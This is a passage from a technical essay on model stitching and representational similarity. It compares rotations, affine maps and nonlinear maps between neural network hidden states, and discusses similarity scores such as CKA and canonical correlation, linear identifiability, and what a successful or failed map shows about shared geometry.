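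The method fits a new map for every message, using the same 64 hidden states that the map then transforms. The targets are the ordinary embeddings of the message's last 64 tokens. The method centres and whitens both sets, rotates the hidden states onto the embeddings and restores the embeddings' covariance. Finally, it rescales each vector to the average embedding length and moves it 30% of the way towards the nearest vocabulary embedding.

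With 64 points in more than 2,000 dimensions, ridge regression can fit its targets almost perfectly. The paper proves that every vector in the ridge output is a mixture of the 64 token embeddings, and that the output converges to those embeddings as the penalty goes to zero. The next copy would then receive little more than the last 64 tokens of the message. The scores are compatible with this, since the ridge version averages 74.9%, between 71.6% for a copy working alone and 78.9% for copies that exchange full text.

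The paper attributes the rotation's better result to its preserving the distances between the whitened hidden states. But whitening so few points almost completely erases their original arrangement. Let the rows of $S$ be the $K = 64$ centred hidden states. If they are linearly independent apart from the centring, and the small regularization constant is negligible, the inner products of the whitened states are

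$$S\left(\tfrac{1}{K}S^\top S\right)^{+}S^\top = K I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $S$, so all 64 points end up equally far apart however they were arranged before. The same is true of the token embeddings if they are independent too, so a rotation can carry one whitened set exactly onto the other. Restoring the covariance then recovers the token embeddings. Ridge regression without a penalty gives the same result.

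By this calculation, the difference between the two versions must come from the regularization constants, repeated tokens or implementation details. The difference may well affect the system's performance, but it is weak evidence about whether preserving angles is better than minimizing squared error, and no evidence about maps between different models.

### Which tasks reward angles and which reward low error

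A rotation does best on tasks that ignore a vector's length and require telling it apart from close alternatives, such as finding one translation among a thousand sentences or making "dog" more likely than "puppy". The directions that separate close alternatives often have little variance that both models share, and least squares shrinks those directions most. Keeping the source's angles helps mainly by preventing this shrinkage.

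Stretching helps when a task depends on the relative strengths of many directions. The clearest example is reproducing the side effects of steering. Stretching can also lower squared error, but so can shrinkage, so a lower error alone doesn't show that a map will be more useful. A single probe or steering vector can transfer despite large errors of either kind, as long as the map preserves its direction.

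Next-token loss probably depends on both. Each of the target's later layers reads a normalized copy of the whole hidden state. Normalization removes an error in overall length but not uneven shrinkage, which can blur the fine distinctions needed to choose between likely next words. A rotation that gives some directions the wrong strength also changes the input to every later layer. We therefore can't tell from retrieval and steering results whether a rotation or an affine map would leave the smaller loss gap. The results suggest that a whitened rotation could leave a smaller gap than either, because it can stretch directions without shrinking the ones that are hard to predict.

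## What each constraint shows about shared geometry

Researchers often take a successful map as evidence that two models share a geometry. "Share a geometry" has at least four meanings, and two models can satisfy one without satisfying another.

### Four meanings of shared geometry

Take two models, run them on the same texts and pair up their hidden states.

| Meaning | What the two sets of states have in common | Map that carries one set onto the other |
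|---|---|---|
| Same shape | Angles and relative distances | Rotation with a shift and a uniform scale |
| Same up to stretching | Straight lines, parallel lines, midpoints, linear features | Invertible affine map |
| Same up to a smooth distortion | Number of dimensions, which regions are connected | Smooth invertible nonlinear map |
| Same information | Which texts have different states | Any one-to-one function |

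Each meaning implies the ones below it. Two models with the same shape also have the same linear features, but the reverse needn't hold.

Stretching changes angles but preserves linear features. Under an invertible matrix $P$, a displacement $\delta$ becomes $\delta P$ and a probe $w$ (written as a column) becomes $P^{-1}w$, so the probe's response is still $\delta P P^{-1} w = \delta w$. Murphy and Brostow regard only these pairings of a probe with a displacement as intrinsic to a model. The map preserves all angles between probes only if $P$ is a scaled rotation.

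A smooth nonlinear map can bend a straight line into a curve, so a linear feature in one model may be nonlinear in the other. Having the same information is a much weaker condition than being related by such a map. A model that gave every text its own random vector would meet it, even though its states would have no useful arrangement.

Maiorca argues that two models trained on the same data for the same task should learn the same shape, because they have to draw the same distinctions, such as keeping cats near dogs and away from vehicles. On this view, architecture and random initialization mostly affect the coordinates, while the angles between related concepts stay the same. The argument's weak point is that training rewards correct predictions, and different sets of angles can produce the same predictions.

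### Invariances of the similarity scores

Three common similarity scores use the same table of products $M = X^\top Y$ as the Procrustes solution. With centred states and singular values $\sigma_i$ of $M$, they are

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}, \qquad \text{Procrustes score} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}, \qquad \text{CCA} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \rho_i,$$

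where the $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations, the singular values of the same table after whitening both sets. Shape metrics turn such scores into distances. For example, the arccosine of the Procrustes score is a proper distance between shapes.

Rotating or uniformly rescaling either set doesn't change CKA or the Procrustes score, and both equal 1 only if the sets have the same shape, so they match the first meaning. Mean canonical correlation matches the second, because it stays the same under any invertible affine map and so equals 1 for a stretched copy. No common score matches the third exactly. The usual candidate is the share of each text's nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, but even a stretch can change which neighbours are nearest.

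A score can have the right invariances and still be hard to interpret. Suppose two models each have 100 uncorrelated coordinates. The first coordinate has variance 100 and is the same in both models. The other 99 have variance 1 and are unrelated between the models. CKA is 0.99, the Procrustes score is 0.50 and mean canonical correlation is 0.01. CKA is high because it squares the singular values, so a single large direction can determine almost the whole score.

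This sensitivity shows up in real models. Murphy and Brostow compared late-layer hidden states for 1,456 words across language models from five families. CKA averaged 0.76 on the raw states and 0.88 after they clipped extreme values.

Canonical correlations have the opposite weakness: they give a direction with almost no variance as much weight as the direction with the most variance. They're also inflated in small samples. With $n$ texts and $d$ coordinates, the average squared correlation between two unrelated sets is about $d/n$, so 4,000 texts at a width of 768 give correlations of around 0.4 by chance. SVCCA partly avoids these problems by dropping low-variance directions first, but that step depends on scale, so the method isn't fully invariant to stretching.

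*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects scores of this type to stitching by bounding the stitched model's error in terms of kernel alignment, the quantity underlying CKA. A high score therefore guarantees a good stitch, but the bound doesn't let one infer a high score from a good stitch.

### The inference from a working map

Written out, the usual reasoning has two premises and a conclusion.

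1. A map of kind K joins the two models with a small loss gap.
2. Maps of kind K are too simple to create the structure that the target's later layers need.
3. Therefore the source's hidden states already had that structure, up to a map of kind K.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion covers only what the later layers need for the test texts. A map may discard or distort every other direction without raising the loss. "Shared structure" therefore means only shared task-relevant structure, not a full match between the two sets of hidden states.

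Establishing the first premise takes more than a simple measurement, because a low loss is informative only if the test requires the target's later layers to perform their normal computation. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found that image models can pass stitching tests when stitched to models that use very different information, and even when stitched to clustered random noise.

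Their simplest experiments use handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to classify the images by digit, with colours assigned at random, and another learned to classify them by colour, with digits assigned at random. Smith and colleagues joined the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network, with a trainable linear layer between them. They trained and tested this layer on images in which each digit had its own background colour, such as red for every 0. The stitched model was more accurate than the digit network alone.

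The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a network on plain patches of colour and stitched it to one trained on grey digits, using only colour patches to fit and test the join. The digit network scored 99.0% on its own task, and the stitched model scored 100% on colours at every layer they tried. In a third version, they replaced the source network with ten clusters of random vectors, one for each class, and these also stitched successfully.

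On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, clustered noise scored under 5% when the join came before the first or second block of a ResNet-50, 97% when it came before the third, and 100% at later joins. The receiving network's own accuracy was 76%.

The clusters explain most of this. An affine map can send up to $d+1$ points in general position anywhere, so it can send the ten cluster centres to ten places that the later layers classify as the ten digits. The later layers then only have to select one of ten outputs. In support of this explanation, Smith and colleagues found that increasing the noise around each centre lowered the accuracy.

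A rotation has much less freedom, but it might pass the same test. Ten random vectors in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart, and well-trained classifiers often space their classes fairly evenly too. A rotation with a uniform scale could then line up the two sets of centres. Smith and colleagues didn't test this.

Next-token prediction is a harder test because it doesn't reduce to a few clusters. At a width of 768, an affine map can send at most 769 points to arbitrary positions, whereas GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and far more contexts to tell apart. The objection is still serious for narrow tests of language models, such as multiple-choice questions with four answers. In Tedeschini's thesis, some stitched models partly learned a wrongly numbered vocabulary, which suggests that the objection isn't limited to images.

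*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) replies directly to Smith and colleagues. It attributes the failure to the fact that stitching doesn't account for invariances, which are changes in the input that a model doesn't respond to. The colour network is invariant to the digit and the digit network to the colour, but a test on images where colour and digit always agree can't reveal this. The paper also argues that task-loss training can be too permissive and activation matching too strict. It instead proposes training the map so that every later layer up to the second-to-last behaves as it does in the unmodified target.

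Activation matching alone wouldn't have fully fixed the problem in Smith's first experiment. Colour predicts the digit perfectly on those images, so a least-squares map could send each colour to the average state for its digit. Testing the map on an image whose colour and digit don't match, such as a red 7, would show whether it did this.

### What an unrestricted map can match

The second premise is plausible for a rotation but false for an unrestricted nonlinear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves a version of this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher transforms the network's hidden state with an invertible alignment map, replaces some of the resulting coordinates with those from a different input, and transforms the state back. If the network's output changes as the algorithm's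 would under the corresponding swap, the result counts as a match.

The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer gives two inputs the same hidden state.
- Every output is reachable from some hidden state at every layer.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map matches the network to any algorithm for that task. Success with an unrestricted map is therefore uninformative.

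The argument is even simpler for stitching. If the source has a different hidden state for every text, a map can send each state to the target's own state for the same text, which gives a loss gap of exactly zero. The source's weights could even be random, provided it has attention layers before the join, because Sutter and colleagues show that an untrained transformer almost surely keeps inputs distinct if one ignores rounding. Nearly any two transformers therefore contain the same information about a text, so the fourth meaning rules out almost no pair of them.

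Such a map could be very complicated, and its existence doesn't mean that training could find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one for Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. After a prompt such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names.

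With a large enough nonlinear map, even untrained models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. These models couldn't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them and the map must have supplied part of the solution. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learned the task, but their states could also be aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately after full training than before it.

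The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before then. Maps of one or two layers did so only later, and a rotation came close only once training was complete. Sutter and colleagues don't claim a clean separation even there, because their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task.

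### Capacity limits, controls and held-out data

The most direct reply to the second objection is to limit the map's capacity. Parameter count is only a rough guide to that capacity. At a width of 768, a rotation has almost 300,000 parameters, far more than it would need to line up ten classes. The map's freedom has to be small relative to the number of different situations in the test, and next-token loss on varied text meets this requirement better than accuracy on a narrow task does.

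Another safeguard is the control with an untrained source, which *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* proposes as a measure of unwanted learning. This control would have revealed the problem in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, since the untrained models matched perfectly. If a rotation gives a small gap with the trained source and a huge one with the untrained source, the second premise is well supported. If a connector does well with both, the result mainly shows what the connector can do, and is weak evidence of shared geometry.

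Held-out data can also show whether a map generalizes. Sutter and colleagues fitted the nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names. It did well on new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with different names. Held-out text from the same collection is therefore a weak test. A better test changes the subject matter or uses texts in which two cues that normally agree point to different next words.

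One can also report the loss for maps of several sizes, which shows how large a map must be to reach a given loss. This is more informative than whether the largest map succeeds. In the Pythia experiment, the largest nonlinear map succeeded throughout training, but the size needed to succeed fell. Sutter and colleagues find it natural to read this as support for linear features, but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

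There is no fixed way to weigh a map's complexity against its loss. One candidate is description length, which adds roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$ nats for each extra parameter on $n$ tokens. At a width of 4,096, an affine map has 8.4 million more parameters than a rotation. To justify them, it would have to lower the loss by 0.77 nats per token over 100 million tokens, but by only 0.01 nats per token over 10 billion. The preferred map depends on an arbitrary choice of how much text to consider, so publishing the whole curve is better than declaring one size correct.

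### The inference from a failed map

The converse argument needs its own premises.

1. The fitted map of kind K leaves a large loss gap.
2. The fitting would have found a good map of kind K if one existed.
3. Two models that share structure up to K would have a small gap.
4. Therefore the two models don't share structure up to K.

The first premise can be true for reasons unrelated to the map. Mismatched tokens, an unsuitable pair of layers or a special token missing from the fitting data can each produce a large gap. A weak source can do the same. Smith and colleagues took a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, where local texture can no longer be used to identify what is in the picture, and stitched it into a standard ImageNet network. The stitched model's accuracy was at most 49%, against 76% for the standard network. In the other direction, the stitched model was more accurate than its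 receiving network at several layers. Smith and colleagues suspect the reason is that the stylized network was less good at its own task.

The second premise is safest for rotations and affine maps fitted by activation matching. These maps can be solved for exactly, so a poor fit can't be due to failed training, though it could still be due to too little data. Smith and colleagues note that when a map is fitted by gradient training, even a linear one, a poor fit could mean either that no good map exists or that training failed to find it.

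A planted example would help separate these cases. This would mean transforming a single model's hidden states with a known matrix, adding realistic noise, and checking whether the fitting procedure recovers the matrix and achieves a small loss gap. If the procedure fails even when a correct map is known to exist, its failure between two real models means little.

The third premise is true by definition when the structure is shared exactly and the map reproduces every target state. It may not hold when the structure is shared only approximately, because a mismatch in one small but important direction can cause a large loss gap between models whose geometries are nearly identical by most measures.

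In principle, success is most informative when the map is constrained, while a failure is more informative the more flexible the map is. If even a wide, well-trained network can't join two models, the source probably lacks something the target needs, or holds it in a form that a network of that size can't extract. In practice, though, flexible maps are also the most likely to fail because of training problems.

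### Linear identifiability at the last layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that two models with identical output distributions have the same final representation up to an invertible linear map.

Let $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ be the vectors that the two unembeddings read after text $x$, both of width $d$, and let $u_A(t)$ and $u_B(t)$ be the unembedding vectors for token $t$, written as columns. The softmax's normalizing sum cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. If the outputs are equal, then for any tokens $s$ and $t$

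$$h_A(x)\,\big(u_A(s) - u_A(t)\big) = \ln\frac{p(s \mid x)}{p(t \mid x)} = h_B(x)\,\big(u_B(s) - u_B(t)\big).$$

Now choose $d$ pairs of tokens and put the difference vectors into the columns of two $d \times d$ matrices, $D_A$ and $D_B$. This gives $h_A(x)D_A = h_B(x)D_B$ for every text, and so

$$h_B(x) = h_A(x)\,D_A D_B^{-1}.$$

The proof requires both matrices to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This condition needs at least $d+1$ tokens, and language models have many more.

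The proof does not require $D_A D_B^{-1}$ to be a rotation. For example, doubling one coordinate of every final hidden state and halving the same coordinate of every unembedding vector leaves all the scores unchanged. Equal outputs therefore establish shared geometry in the second sense but not the first.

The rotation symmetry argument has a different starting point. It identifies the coordinate changes that a transformer can absorb, given how it normalizes its hidden states, whereas linear identifiability concerns any two models with the same outputs, whatever their internal design. The two can be combined at the last layer. If both models apply RMSNorm before the unembedding, and one folds the gains into the unembedding, every $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ has length $\sqrt{d}$. The matrix $A = D_A D_B^{-1}$ must then preserve the length of every such vector:

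$$h_A(x)\,\big(AA^\top - I\big)\,h_A(x)^\top = 0 \quad \text{for all } x.$$

With sufficiently varied texts, this is possible only if $AA^\top = I$, so $A$ is a rotation after all.

Before the final normalization, the two hidden states need only have the same direction after the rotation. The ratio of their lengths can vary from text to text because normalization removes differences in length. A rotation would join such models with no loss gap, even if no affine map could reproduce the target's states exactly. Their geometries would therefore seem different when measured by squared error but the same when measured by next-token loss.

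The theorem doesn't extend to earlier layers, where two models could reach the same outputs by different steps. Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA to compare four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and found the last layers more similar than any of three earlier ones. This fits the theory, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply because the four models differ in their outputs and widths. In smaller image experiments, linear similarity rose with more data, longer training and wider networks.

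### Nearly equal outputs

The theorem requires exactly equal outputs, which real models never have. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models' outputs can be arbitrarily close while their final hidden states are far from any linear relation. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the other is correct.

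Their construction starts with a model whose unembedding vectors all have length $\rho$. Each hidden state is closest in angle to the vector for its predicted token. To make the second model, they shuffle the unembedding vectors among the tokens and move each group of hidden states along with its predicted token's vector. A state keeps its angle to that vector, but its angles to all the others change. As $\rho$ grows, both models give the predicted token a probability close to 1, so their divergence shrinks towards zero. The hidden states don't depend on $\rho$, and for suitable shuffles no linear map relates the two models' hidden states.

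The divergence misses this difference because it gives unlikely tokens hardly any weight. Suppose one model gives "carburetor" a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion. The log probabilities differ by 6.9 nats. In the proof of linear identifiability, that counts as much as an equal difference for a likely token, but it adds only about 0.000007 nats to the divergence.

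Nielsen and colleagues also found trained image classifiers with similar accuracy but dissimilar representations, apparently for the same reason. Language models should be less prone to extreme cases of this, because ordinary text rarely allows near-certain predictions and the loss depends on the relative probabilities of several plausible tokens. But most of the vocabulary is very unlikely in any given context, so the loss only weakly constrains much of the final geometry.

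A small loss gap is an even weaker condition than a small divergence. Two models can have equal average loss even if one predicts names better and the other predicts verbs better. Inferring a shared geometry from equal loss therefore assumes both that equal loss implies similar predictions and that similar predictions imply similar representations.

Nielsen and colleagues recover a guarantee by using a distance based on the variation in log-probability differences, which doesn't give unlikely tokens less weight. If two models are within $\epsilon$ by this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2d\epsilon$. For a width $d$ of 4,096, the factor $2d$ is 8,192, so the outputs would have to be extremely close for the bound to be useful. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) applies the same idea to logits, the scores before the softmax. For stitching,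 this suggests comparing the stitched model's full set of log probabilities with the target's, as well as their average loss.

### Three hard cases

The definitions are clear when one set of hidden states is an exact transformation of another. In the following cases, the similarity scores conflict with one another or don't reflect what they are meant to measure.

| Case | CKA | Procrustes score | Mean canonical correlation |
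|---|---|---|---|
| Same two-coordinate signal, independent noise | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Copy with one of 100 equal coordinates stretched tenfold | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 50 equal features, contained in a model with 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

**Equal geometry, different noise.** The first row uses the two noisy models from the section on affine maps. Their signals are identical, but no score is close to 1 because every score compares whole hidden states, including the noise. Their geometries count as equal only if we apply the definition to just the part that the models share.

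Isolating that part is harder if the models have different amounts of noise. Suppose only the source is noisy. The best affine map from source to target multiplies the two axes by 0.8 and 0.2, while the best map back multiplies them by 1 and 1. The earlier method for separating real stretching from shrinkage takes the square root of the ratio of the forward factor to the backward factor, which here gives 0.89 and 0.45. This looks like real stretching, even though the signals are identical. Covariances between two models aren't enough to distinguish extra noise in one from a real difference in scale.

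A third model can. If $Z$ holds its centred hidden states for the same texts, and its noise is unrelated to the noise in the other two, then

$$P = (Z^\top X)^{-1} Z^\top Y$$

estimates the map from source to target without shrinkage. In the example it gives the identity. Economists use the same method, under the name of instrumental variables, to correct for measurement error. It requires three models of equal width that all share the signal, and it becomes unstable in directions that the third model hardly represents.

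**A stretched copy.** The copy in the second row runs the original model up to the join, then multiplies one coordinate by 10. Its later layers first divide that coordinate by 10, so both models give the same output for every text. The two models have the same geometry up to stretching but not the same shape, and the low CKA comes entirely from the stretched coordinate.

The best rotation is the identity, which leaves 41% of the squared length unexplained. The copy's later layers would then receive the stretched coordinate at a tenth of its usual size, so the loss gap could be large if they rely on it. An affine map can reproduce the stretch, so it leaves no gap. The rotation fails because distances between activations differ in the two models, even though the models compute the same thing. A transformer with normalization couldn't undo this stretch without the extra division step, so two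 ordinary models are unlikely to differ in this way.

**A small model inside a large one.** In the third row, the larger model has all 50 features of the smaller one plus 50 more. A projection followed by a rotation maps the larger model's states exactly onto the smaller model's. No map can recover the larger model's states from the smaller model's, because two texts that differ only in the extra features have the same state in the smaller model. All four meanings in the first table fail for the pair as a whole, although a subspace of the larger model contains the smaller model's geometry intact. The mean canonical correlation is 1 despite this difference, because it averages over only as many directions as the smaller model has.

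*On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* uses a one-directional notion of affine closeness, which ranks the larger model above the smaller. For stitching, this means fitting and reporting maps in both directions. If a small model's features were a subset of a large model's, joining the large model's early layers to the small model's later layers would leave no loss gap. The gap in the other direction would depend on how much the large model's later layers use the extra features.

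Chen and colleagues' affine joins are partly consistent with that picture. For all three model families, the gap was smaller from large to small than from small to large. But no gap from large to small was zero, so either the large models don't linearly represent everything that the small ones do at the chosen layers, or the fitted maps were not good enough to extract it.
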